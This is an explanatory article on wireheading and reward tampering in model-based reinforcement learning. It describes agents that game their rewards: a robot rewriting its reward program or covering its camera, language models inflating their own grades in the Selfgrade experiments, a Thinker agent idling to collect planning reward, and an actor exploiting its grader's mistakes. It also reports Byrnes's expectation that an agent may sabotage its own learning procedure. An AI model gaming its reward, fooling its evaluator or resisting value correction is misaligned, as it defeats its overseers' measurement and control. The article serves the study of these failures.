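# Wireheading through imagined scenarios and learned world models

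## How an agent learns and plans from imagined experience

In AI research, wireheading means raising one's own reward signal by interfering with the machinery that produces or measures it. Whether an AI system would do this is harder to predict when the system can look ahead. Some systems learn a model of their surroundings, then use the futures it generates to practise or choose their actions. Such a system might pursue reward that exists only in its model. It might also predict the results of tampering with the reward machinery before it has ever tried. A more accurate model fixes only the first of these faults. Telling them apart requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

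### A robot, a room and a wall

In a simple example, a robot starts in the near left corner of a floor five squares across and four deep. A green charging pad lies in the near right corner. A wall fills the middle column except for a doorway in the farthest square. The designer wants the robot to park on the pad.

The robot is the agent, and the room is its environment. The state is the square the robot is on, and each action moves it one square in one of four directions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. After every move, a program called the reward function gives the robot a 1 if the move brought it onto the pad, which ends the run, and a 0 otherwise. These numbers are the robot's only information about what the designer wants. The program uses the image from the robot's camera to determine whether the robot has reached the pad.

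What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route through the doorway takes ten moves and has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Without the wall, a straight line to the pad would take four moves and have a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) also interprets γ as a chance of stopping, where the agent behaves as if each step had a probability 1−γ of being the last. The effective planning horizon is therefore 1/(1−γ), or ten moves for this robot. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only the next reward.

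A value function estimates the future return from each state. Under the best policy, the doorway, five moves from the pad, has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

A real robot can rarely observe its position directly. It has a camera, and two corners of a room can look alike, so the agent has to keep a belief state, an internal summary of what its past observations imply about where it is now. Computing the ideal belief state is intractable in most problems, so agents often use the hidden state of a recurrent neural network instead, which carries information from one step to the next.

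### What a world model contains

Learning purely by trial and error takes a lot of experience. Murphy cites Atari programs that needed millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play at normal speed, and a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A world model lets the agent do part of its practice without acting in the environment.

The core of a world model is a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Most world models also have a reward model, which predicts the reward for that step, and some predict whether the run has ended. For the robot on its grid, a lookup table with a row for each combination of square and move would be enough. When the input is camera images, a neural network usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicts the next list.

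Fitting the model starts from a log of real steps, each recording a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training adjusts the model M so that it gives high probability to what the log shows, by minimising the average of

−log M(s′, r | s, a)

over the logged steps. An outcome to which the model gave probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds 0.69.

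The loss is averaged only over logged steps. Suppose the operator who collected the log steered clear of the wall, so every recorded move to the right left the robot one square further right. A network that has learned only that regularity fits the log perfectly, but it also predicts that the robot will pass through the wall, and the loss does not penalize this error. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, but the prediction looks as certain as any other. Murphy warns that a policy may query the model at states for which nobody has collected data, and recommends alternating between fitting the model and gathering new experience with the current policy.

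### Two uses for an imagined trajectory

An imagined trajectory is a run of states, actions and rewards that comes out of the world model. Agents use such trajectories in two ways. In training in imagination, which Murphy calls background planning, they serve as practice material:

```
repeat:
    run the policy in the real room and add the steps to the log
    fit the world model to the log
    repeat many times:
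        s = a state drawn from the log
        for h = 1 to H:
            a = policy(s)
            s, r = model(s, a)      # the robot does not move
        update the value function and policy on these H steps
```

A common update for the value function is V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where η is a small step size. The first imagined arrival on the pad raises the value of the square just before it, and a later pass raises the value of the square before that. After enough passes, the values increase along the whole path from the robot's corner through the doorway to the pad. A policy that moves toward higher values then reaches the pad on its first real attempt, provided the model was right. Dyna, the 1990 ancestor of these methods, applies updates to both real and imagined steps. Dreamer, a family of agents that has learned Atari games and Minecraft tasks, trains its policy on imagined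 steps.

Decision-time planning leaves the policy alone and uses the model afresh before each move:

```
repeat:
    s = current state
    for n = 1 to N:
        draw a sequence of d actions
        run it through the model from s
        score[n] = r_1 + γ r_2 + ... + γ^(d-1) r_d + γ^d V(last state)
    make the first move of the best-scoring sequence
```

The robot makes one move, looks again and replans. The last term in the score, the value estimate, matters whenever d is short. A five-move search can't reach the pad through the doorway, so without that estimate every legitimate plan would score zero.

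Drawing the sequences at random is called random shooting, and it soon becomes inefficient. There are about a million sequences of ten moves, and only sixteen of them take the robot through the doorway to the pad. A thousand random draws have a 1.5% chance of including one. Better searches draw new sequences similar to those that scored well, or start from a policy prior, which is a network's first guess at good actions. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and Atari, uses a policy prior to guide a tree search.

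Planning at decision time is slow because the search starts again at every move. But the same dynamics model can work with any reward function, so changing the function that scores the imagined futures changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without retraining. Many systems use the model for both learning and planning.

### The rats and the word

The word "wireheading" goes back, through fiction, to an accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. James Olds, a postdoctoral student of the psychologist Donald Hebb according to the history *On 'modified human agents'*, was passing small currents into the brains of rats when one rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the current itself, and that it worked energetically and persistently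 for the stimulation. Nobody verified the electrode's exact location. Olds and Milner published in 1954. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of work on self-stimulation and depression, reports that rats in such experiments prefer the current to food and water.

The name "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's stories, from 1969 on, a wirehead is an addict with an electric current running into the pleasure centre of the brain. Programmers borrowed the word, and the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker usage, defines a *wirehead* as a hardware enthusiast or an expert in local networks.

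In AI, "wireheading" returned to a meaning close to its original one, though its scope varies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses it for any manipulation of the process that measures reward, and classes it as a type of reward hacking.

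The rats are an imperfect precedent for an agent that plans, because they did not have to foresee anything. Experimenters implanted the electrode, and the rats discovered its effect by experiencing it.

### Four ways for the robot to fail

The robot whose log contains no contact with the wall has a model in which four moves to the right earn 0.73 and the doorway route earns 0.39, so the planner sends it straight into the wall, where it earns nothing. This is model exploitation, in which optimising against the model's errors produces behaviour that scores well in the model and badly in reality. Even random shooting easily finds the false route. One sequence in 256 begins with four moves to the right, so a thousand draws include at least one such sequence 98% of the time.

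Suppose instead that the robot's model is accurate and the designer makes the mistake. The reward program gives a reward of 1 for every arrival on the pad, but the designer has forgotten the line of code that ends the run when the robot arrives. The robot goes round by the doorway, steps onto the pad, and then keeps stepping off and on again instead of parking. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function as written while failing to do what the designer wanted.

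In the third failure, the reward program is correct, but it runs on a computer the robot can reach. The robot needs three moves to get to the computer and replace the program with one that gives a reward of 1 on every move forever. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the designer expects the program in use to match the intended one, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. They define reward-function tampering as influencing the program by making one of these conditions fail. Corrupting the human feedback that trains a reward function also counts.

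Lastly, suppose the robot cannot reach the program but a photograph of the pad lies nearby. In two moves the robot fetches the photograph and holds it over the lens, and the program gives reward for an arrival that never happened. Everitt and colleagues count an action as input tampering if it pushes the relation between the observations and the task-relevant facts outside its intended range. Turning the camera changes the view but keeps that relation within the range. The photograph pushes it outside, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it but the image no longer shows where the robot is.

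With γ = 0.9, and each opportunity taken by itself, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Return in the model | Return in reality | Parked on the pad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round by the doorway | 0.39 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Drive through the wall (model exploitation) | 0.73 | 0 | No |
| Step on and off the pad (reward hacking) | 2.04 | 2.04 | No |
| Rewrite the program (reward-function tampering) | 7.29 | 7.29 | No |
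| Cover the lens (input tampering) | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

The value given for rewriting the reward program assumes that the planner counts the reward the new program would give. The same future gets zero reward under the current program.

Only the plan through the wall depends on a false model. Once the robot has bumped into the wall a few times and refitted its model to the new log, the model stops predicting a high reward for that plan. The other three bad plans rest on correct predictions, which experience confirms. To plan to rewrite the reward program, the robot also needs a model that is right about things that have little to do with crossing a room: that a program pays the reward, that it is stored on that computer, and that different code would pay more. The robot cannot represent this plan if its model covers only floor squares, so making the model richer and more accurate, which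 corrects the first failure, may also make tampering possible.

An agent can also learn to tamper with its reward without foresight. Africa and Ting trained two small language models by trial and error, with no planning over imagined futures, and in one condition used each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. On a summarising task, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. Part of that gap was ordinary overconfidence, since its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward. When the grades set the reward, they exceeded accuracy by about 0.92. The difference, about 0.37, is a better measure of the effect of giving the model control over its reward.

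The boundaries between the four are less firm than the robot example suggests. Africa and Ting list, as a case of reward hacking, a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. This could equally count as input tampering by the test that Everitt and colleagues propose. They also point out that a description of states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether tampering has taken place, because someone must first say which part of the world is the reward function and what the designer intended for it. Failures can also combine. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that some harmless file controls the reward, the robot may cross the room to edit it and gain nothing. This is attempted tampering, but it is caused by a model error, as was the drive into the wall.

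## When imagined reward acts as real reward

A world model's prediction of reward is only a number in memory. It acts as a reward when a learning rule uses it to make the preceding behaviour more or less likely. An agent can therefore reward itself through imagined scenarios only if its designer has set it up to learn from these predictions.

### Scores that only rank plans

In decision-time planning, imagined reward does not act as real reward. The robot uses the scores to pick a move, then discards them. Adding 100 to every score would not change the choice. The robot also could not gain by sitting still and replaying the winning plan, because no part of it keeps a running total of imagined reward. A false score can still send it into a wall, but the search does not change the policy or value function. Some planners, including MuZero, do train on the results of their searches, so the scores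 affect their later behaviour.

### Practising on reward that never arrived

When an agent trains in imagination, the value-function update has no term for where a reward came from, so a reward from the learned model changes the value function exactly as the same reward from the real environment would.

By practicing in the model that lacks the wall, the robot learns that the square just left of the wall, three straight moves from the pad, is worth 0.9², or 0.81. In the real room, driving right from that square leaves the robot where it is, so under this policy the square is worth 0.

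A few real bumps hardly lower the estimate V. After a bump, the agent is still in the same overrated square, so the update's target is 0.9V and V falls by only 0.1ηV, where η is the step size. Each imagined step moves V back toward 0.81. If the agent makes one real update for every imagined one, the two effects balance when 0.81 − V = 0.1V, which gives V ≈ 0.74. With ten imagined updates for each real one, V settles at about 0.80.

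Refitting the model to a log that contains the bumps corrects the robot's error, because further practice then lowers the estimate. In Dreamer, real outcomes that are worse than predicted affect the policy mainly in this way.

Here, imagined reward serves the same function as real reward. But the agent cannot choose when to imagine, from which state or for how many steps, because the training loop fixes all three.

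### Thinker, an agent that steers its own imagination

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that controls what it imagines. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model. At each step it picks a move to try and decides whether to jump back to the present state. The algorithm forces it back at a depth of five, since a learned model may be wrong further ahead. Nobody programs the search, so the agent has to learn what is worth imagining.

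The agent receives a reward of 0 for imaginary steps and the environment's reward for real steps. The same reward signal trains both kinds of action, and the discount factor per step is set to γ^(1/20) so that the extra steps do not shrink later rewards. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames, against 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. Imagined mistakes do not reduce the agent's reward. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, it sometimes missed the ball in imagination and then returned it in the game.

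Because real reward can come only once in 20 steps, Chung and colleagues also tried an auxiliary "planning reward" on imaginary steps:

planning reward at step k = c × (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)

Here gₖ is the highest predicted return of any trajectory imagined since the last real move, and c sets the strength of the planning reward. Within one round of imagining, the total planning reward is c times the improvement on the starting estimate, so imagining the same trajectory again adds nothing. But gₖ resets after each real move, and the agent can then find the same plan and be rewarded for it again. The paper warns that an agent could accumulate a lot of planning reward by doing nothing in its real moves while imagining a good plan.

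Suppose the grid robot stands in the doorway, five moves from the pad, and planning reward is added to the reward for its real moves with c = 1. It imagines the route, worth 0.66, and stays put. Its real return is 0, so its value estimate for the doorway falls toward 0, and each new round of imagining gives it nearly 0.66 again. With γ = 0.9 per real move, idling forever is worth about 6.6. Driving to the pad earns 0.66 of real reward and little planning reward, because planning can barely improve on accurate value estimates.

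Chung and colleagues prevent this by separating the two rewards. The agent learns a separate value for each. It treats each round of imagining as its own episode, so finding a plan in the next round gives no credit to idling in the current one. The algorithm also sets the planning term to zero whenever it trains a real move. During training, c falls steadily from 1 to 0. The main experiments used the planning reward with this schedule, but removing the reward made no significant difference to the solving rate.

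They conjecture that it mattered so little because an agent trained purely on real reward would still get something like a reward for a promising thought. At each step the agent learns from the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better things look than they did a moment ago. If the value function comes to track the best plan found so far, then finding a better plan makes δ positive even though r is 0. Discounting aside, δ then equals the planning reward.

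It would have to pay it back, though. Over an episode, the discounted errors add up to

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − V(s₀)

where G is the return the agent really received. The values in between cancel. A thought that raises V by 0.5 and leads to nothing produces errors of about −0.5 later on.

### Agents that grade themselves

When a model's own grade is its reward, no later outcome corrects a grade that is too high. Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In Control, an outside score set the reward. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside score still set the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts.

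They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic, and write one-sentence news summaries, which were scored by word overlap with a reference. In Selfgrade, where the model set its own reward, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries. In Honest, the excess was near zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic. Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.20 in Control, four times its accuracy in Selfgrade.

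Word overlap is seldom near 1 even for a good summary, so a model that rates a decent summary 0.7 looks overconfident by this measure. This inflates the overconfidence figures on summaries for both Honest and Selfgrade.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task success and grade inflation as two sources of reward. But Selfgrade did not reward accuracy, and a simpler reading is that training did not change Mistral's existing arithmetic skill.

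They also prove that inflation is the best policy under certain assumptions. Suppose honest work earns at most r_task per step on average, with r_task below 1, and a manipulating action that is always available earns 1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1−γ). Working honestly for one step and then doing as well as possible is worth at most r_task + γ/(1−γ). Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − r_task for any γ. Making the agent myopic gives no protection, because this gap remains even at γ = 0. The proof concerns the optimal policy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

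### Could pleasant thoughts beat real success?

The Thinker conjecture suggests a more general worry, which runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses its thoughts in much the way it chooses its moves.
2. One value function rates whatever the agent has in mind, so a vividly imagined success gets a high rating.
3. The learning rule strengthens whatever came just before a rise in the rating.
4. Imagining success is cheaper than achieving it.
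5. So the agent will spend more and more of its time imagining success.

Thinker satisfies the first premise by design and may come close to satisfying the second and third. The argument is weakest at the step from the premises to the conclusion, because the strengthening in premise 3 doesn't last. When a thought raises the expectation of reward but no reward follows, the error is negative and the thought's rating falls.

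An agent that plans further ahead takes longer to learn that its daydream is worthless. Suppose the robot sits and daydreams in a single unchanging state with value V. Each step brings no reward and leads back to the same state, so each update multiplies V by 1 − η(1−γ). With η = 0.1, V halves in 69 updates if γ = 0.9 and in 693 if γ = 0.99.

The correction works only if real outcomes reach the value function, and ordinary design choices can prevent that. If the developer freezes the value function at deployment, the daydream keeps its rating. If the updates run on imagined steps, the reward model assigns reward to the imagined success, which reinforces the daydream's rating until real data changes the model. A plan that the agent rates highly but never tries produces no outcome to learn from. Without Thinker's safeguards, a bonus for good thoughts can outweigh the missing reward indefinitely.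 In Selfgrade, the agent itself produces the signal that should correct the value function.

### Desires about the world and desires about the signal

The daydreaming argument assumes that the agent wants a high rating. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) describes agents for which this is usually false. Such an agent cannot ask its reward function about hypothetical situations, so it has to learn from experience what brings reward. Its desires are ratings attached to things in its world model, such as candy or a charging pad. A separate, simple learning procedure compares those ratings with the reward the agent receives. If the agent rated a situation at 10 and the reward was −5, the procedure lowers the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about.

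The planner in such an agent works toward the pad. It works toward the reward signal only if the world model includes that signal and the signal has acquired a high rating. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. If the agent develops either, he expects the weak one.

Timing is one reason. If credit goes mainly to what slightly precedes a surprise in reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much. Another reason is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Suppose the concept "pad" already predicts a reward of 1, and the robot then learns that a number in a memory register also goes to 1 whenever it parks. The prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the register gets no credit.

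That second protection lasts only as long as the pad and the register occur together. If a fault or a chance action gives the robot reward without the pad, the error is 1 and the register is an obvious candidate for the credit. Olds and Milner's rats were in a similar position, since nothing they knew predicted the effect of the current. Byrnes leaves it open whether a robot controlled by a reward button would try to seize the button. His account gives no reassurance about a planner whose score is the predicted reward signal, because a designer who builds one has made it pursue reward by construction.

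On this account, some thoughts produce real reward in the brain. When a person who is low on salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, a learned part of the brain predicts salt. The brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, then rewards the thought. The bodily measurement limits when a thought can be rewarded, but the reward also depends on the prediction, so a false belief that salt is coming would produce the same reward. Byrnes suggests a similar mixture of measurement and prediction for AI systems, where true feedback will be scarce.

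An agent that wants the pad has a reason to prevent anything, including real reward, from changing that want. Byrnes therefore expects such an agent, by default, to sabotage the learning procedure if the agent comes to understand it.

### What should count as wireheading

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of wireheading, so whether any of this counts depends on the definition used. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observes that an agent without a reward signal has no precise counterpart to the rats' behaviour. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, expects any definition to leave some ambiguous cases.

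The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) uses "wireheading" only for tampering directly with the reward signal before it reaches the learning algorithm. It treats reward hacking, input tampering and reward-function tampering as separate categories. Under that scheme, an idle Thinker agent would be reward hacking, because its planning reward would work exactly as written. Selfgrade comes closest to wireheading, although the experimenters had given the model control of the signal, so it did not have to tamper with it.

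One commenter would merge all the problems except reward hacking, arguing that a single design, in which the agent judges predicted futures by its current values, solves them all. A cleaning robot that wants less trash lying around gains nothing by smashing its camera, since the trash would still be there. Another commenter objected that this depends on what the current values are. A value function built from a language model might give a high rating to typing a command that promises to feel amazingly good. The defender then narrowed the claim to agents whose values refer to things in the world model rather than to estimates of future reward. Such an agent is close to the one Byrnes describes, but the narrower claim doesn't explain how a designer would give it those values.

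### Plans that fool their evaluator

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner (2022) considers an agent whose goal really is a high score. Its actor proposes plans and its grader scores them. Designers who want diamonds train the actor to seek plans that the grader expects to yield many diamonds. The actor then cares about the grade. A plan that makes diamonds gets a high grade, but so does a plan that exploits a mistake in the grader, and the actor has no reason to prefer the first. The more capable the actor becomes, the more such mistakes it can find. It doesn't have to tamper with the grader's hardware or anything else physical, and the argument would hold even if the grade were Albert Einstein's hypothetical opinion of the plan.

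Turner does not object to rating plans as such. In his main example, a mother can make her child care either about working hard or about plans she would rate as hard work. The first child walks away from friends discussing a video game because he predicts that the talk will distract him in maths class. Both children compare plans, but only the second would welcome one that merely looked like hard work. Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

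Critics replied that instilling a goal directly can also go wrong. If trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for them, it may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. They also pointed out that a grader only has to withstand the plans its actor can find. Considering two or three plans instead of millions does not in itself make an agent safe, because the risk depends on how the agent came up with those plans.

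Turner concedes that someone can fool the first child with misleading information, and claims only that the child does not seek it out. The replies don't refute that difference, but it doesn't show that a directly instilled goal would be the right one. No one in this exchange offers experimental evidence, and Turner calls the child's train of thought speculative.

The robot's planner does not closely resemble either child. It does not benefit from high scores, so it would gain nothing from a plan that only raised them later. But it picks the highest-scoring of a thousand sequences, which favours those its model overrates.

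## Why optimisation seeks out a model's errors

The more plans a planner compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it chooses. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 10 estimates averages about 1.5σ, the highest of 100 about 2.5σ, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9σ.

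*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision makers who commission an analysis of several options and choose the one with the highest estimated value. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than estimated. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that assumes neither a normal distribution nor independence. The chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overestimates the chosen plan by at least as much as the truly best one. Since the error for the truly best plan averages zero, the average error for the chosen plan is zero or an overestimate.

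The effect shrinks slowly as the plans' true values move further apart. With three plans truly worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and σ = 1, the average disappointment is 0.85 when Δ = 0, 0.54 when Δ = 1 and 0.21 when Δ = 2. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding a mistake in their simulation. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two.

If all the plans are equally good, the curse makes the result disappointing, but no other plan would have been better. It does harm when the model is more reliable about some plans than about others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly. Its rivals are all worth 0, but they lead through places with little data, so their estimates have σ = 0.5. The more rivals the planner considers, the more likely it is to choose a worthless one. The chance that at least one outscores the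 familiar plan is 21% with 10 rivals, 90% with 100, and practically 100% with 10,000.

Errors that all plans share do less damage, because they raise or lower every score together. Imagined trajectories all come from one world model, so their errors overlap a lot, and 10,000 trajectories give fewer than 10,000 independent chances for an error to inflate a score. But the wall missing from the robot's model doesn't cancel out in this way, because it raises the score of every route through the wall without changing the score of the doorway route.

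Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate toward a prior expectation, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. With the right probabilities, this removes the optimiser's curse entirely. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. That question is hard to answer for a learned model, which may predict a clear path through a wall as confidently as it predicts anything else.

### Small errors over many steps

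A plan's score usually becomes less reliable as the plan gets longer. The model predicts the second imagined state from the first, which was already slightly wrong, and any error in the second then passes into the third. Let e be the largest error in any single prediction, and let L be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. Each new error is at most L times the old one plus e, so after K steps the error is at most

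e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses this standard argument to explain why one-step accuracy controls planning only indirectly. Suppose each prediction of the robot's position is off by at most 1 cm. After ten steps, the error is at most 10 cm if L = 1 and 26 cm if L = 1.2. With L = 1.2, the bound grows to nearly 1.9 m after twenty steps. If L = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 cm, because the dynamics pull nearby states together.

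According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is normally above 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. For example, a centimetre can decide whether a robot passes through a doorway or catches on the frame. The paper trains a model to predict the state K steps ahead in one jump, which avoids feeding predictions back in, but notes that the distant state is harder to predict directly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews other ways of limiting the drift and concludes that none eliminates it.

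A perfect reward model would not make the score accurate either. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) points out that the reward model has to score the imagined states, which become steadily more wrong. It may correctly assign a reward of 1 to an imagined state in which the robot is standing on the pad, when the real robot would be stuck in the doorway.

The version of the bound in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) also requires e to cover every state and action that the trajectories visit, and the planner determines which ones those are. If it finds a region where the model's predictions are badly wrong and the predicted rewards are high, it will send its trajectories there, and the e measured on the log will no longer apply.

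### From wrong predictions to wrong returns

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that if a model's dynamics are accurate enough for every state and action, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in reality. They proved this result, called the simulation lemma, to work out how often an agent must try each action before it can trust its model.

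Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, taken over all states and actions. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the reward function is known, the usual form of the lemma is

|return in the model − return in reality| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a single wrong transition can make all the reward predicted after it wrong, and the other because the model can make such an error at every step.

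Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this counts too much. Once an imagined run has gone astray, it cannot go astray a second time, but the usual proof keeps charging for new departures until they add up to more than the whole of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and real distributions overlap. At least 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)^t of it remains after t steps. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), their bound comes to

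h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

For a model with δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Effective horizon h | Largest possible return | Usual bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

For a model that is 99% right at each step, over a horizon of 1,000 steps, the usual bound on the error is ten times the largest possible return, so it is uninformative. The new bound is smaller but still allows an error of 91% of that return. No tighter bound holds in general, because the error can be exactly this large. This happens when a robot sits on a square that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of slipping off permanently.

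These bounds compare the same policy in the model and in the real environment. A planning agent chooses the policy that looks best in the model, and that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one.

None of this protects the robot whose model lacks a wall. At the square beside the wall, the model puts all the probability on the wrong next square, so δ = 1. With h = 10, the bound is 9 out of a possible 10, even when the average loss on the robot's log is close to zero. Kearns and Singh avoided the problem by having their algorithm treat every poorly explored state as worthless whenever it planned for reward.

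### Less data, shorter plans

If errors grow with the horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead, even when later rewards matter just as much. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that this is often true. They distinguished the discount factor that defines the task, γ_task, from the one the planner uses, γ.

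Their explanation is that a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more ways to choose wrongly. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is best whatever the dynamics are (leaving ties aside). As γ rises, more policies become the best choice under some possible dynamics. In a task with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that pick one fixed action per state can be best if γ is close enough to 1. With little data, the estimated dynamics are partly noise, and at higher γ that noise affects a choice among more policies.

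With rewards of at most 1 and n samples of every action in every state, they prove that the planner's loss is, with probability at least 1−p, no more than

(γ_task − γ)/((1−γ_task)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it vanishes as γ approaches γ_task. The second is the loss from planning with a noisy model. It rises with γ and falls as n grows, so a longer horizon should work better when there is more data.

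Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, and the agent estimated its model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it averaged no more than about 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount. They found the same pattern in a tree search for a rock-collecting game, where the simulator was accurate and the error came from sampling too few trajectories. An intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

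Shortening the planning horizon does not fix every model error. Jiang and colleagues studied noise that affects all actions alike, whereas the robot's model has an error in one place, close to where the robot starts. Lowering γ increases the effect of that error. At γ = 0.9 the false route through the wall looks about twice as good as the doorway route, and at γ = 0.5 it looks 64 times as good. A search limited to three moves would miss the false route, but it would also miss the pad. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a rollout can be short enough to be useful and still leave out a later danger that depends on the present choice.

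### Two models, two rankings

The results so far measure how wrong a model's numbers are. But a planner can use wrong numbers safely if they put the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define model exploitation by the order alone. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the real dynamics and J′(π) its expected return under the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

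J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

For the robot, π is the doorway route, which earns 0.39 both in reality and in the model, and π′ is the drive into the wall, which earns 0 in reality but 0.73 in the model. The definition doesn't cover whether any planner would compare the two.

It does not apply in two cases. The first is a trivial model, which gives all policies the same return and is therefore harmless but useless. The second is a pair of equivalent models, which rank all policies identically, including ties, however much their predictions differ.

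The paper proves that if the agent can adjust its policy smoothly, even a good model will reverse some pair of policies unless it is trivial or equivalent to the truth. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the return in reality and 0.01 in the model. Raising q by 0.01 adds 0.01 in reality and 0.02 in the model. Each change is an improvement in both reality and the model, so testing them one at a time would not reveal a problem. But raising p by 0.01 while lowering q by 0.01 increases the real return by 0.01 and decreases the predicted return by 0.01, which is a reversal.

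The gradient of the return is the direction in policy space in which the return rises fastest. In the example, the real gradient is proportional to (2, 1) and the model's to (1, 2). Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. To rule out such steps, the gradients must point in the same direction at every policy where both are nonzero. The proof shows that the two worlds then rank all policies identically. It relies on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If a relation between functions of this kind holds throughout a small region of policy space, it must hold everywhere.

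It follows that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models are exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set. A set is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small adjustment of that policy is also in it. The set of all policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state contains an open set. So does the set of policies within any given margin of the best one, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting an agent to good policies therefore does not prevent exploitability.

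The theorem applies only to tasks with finitely many states that the agent observes directly, which excludes a robot with a camera. The agent must also be able to adjust its action probabilities in each state separately. A neural network with fewer weights than the environment has states cannot do that, so the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open set.

### Short lists of policies

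An agent that chooses from a fixed list of policies is also outside the theorem, because a finite list contains no open set. For reward functions, a finite list really does help. Skalse and colleagues, whose 2022 definition of reward hacking has the same form with two reward functions in place of two dynamics models, proved that on a finite list some imperfect substitute for the true reward never reverses a pair. It differs from the true reward only in its ties. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes some degenerate lists.)

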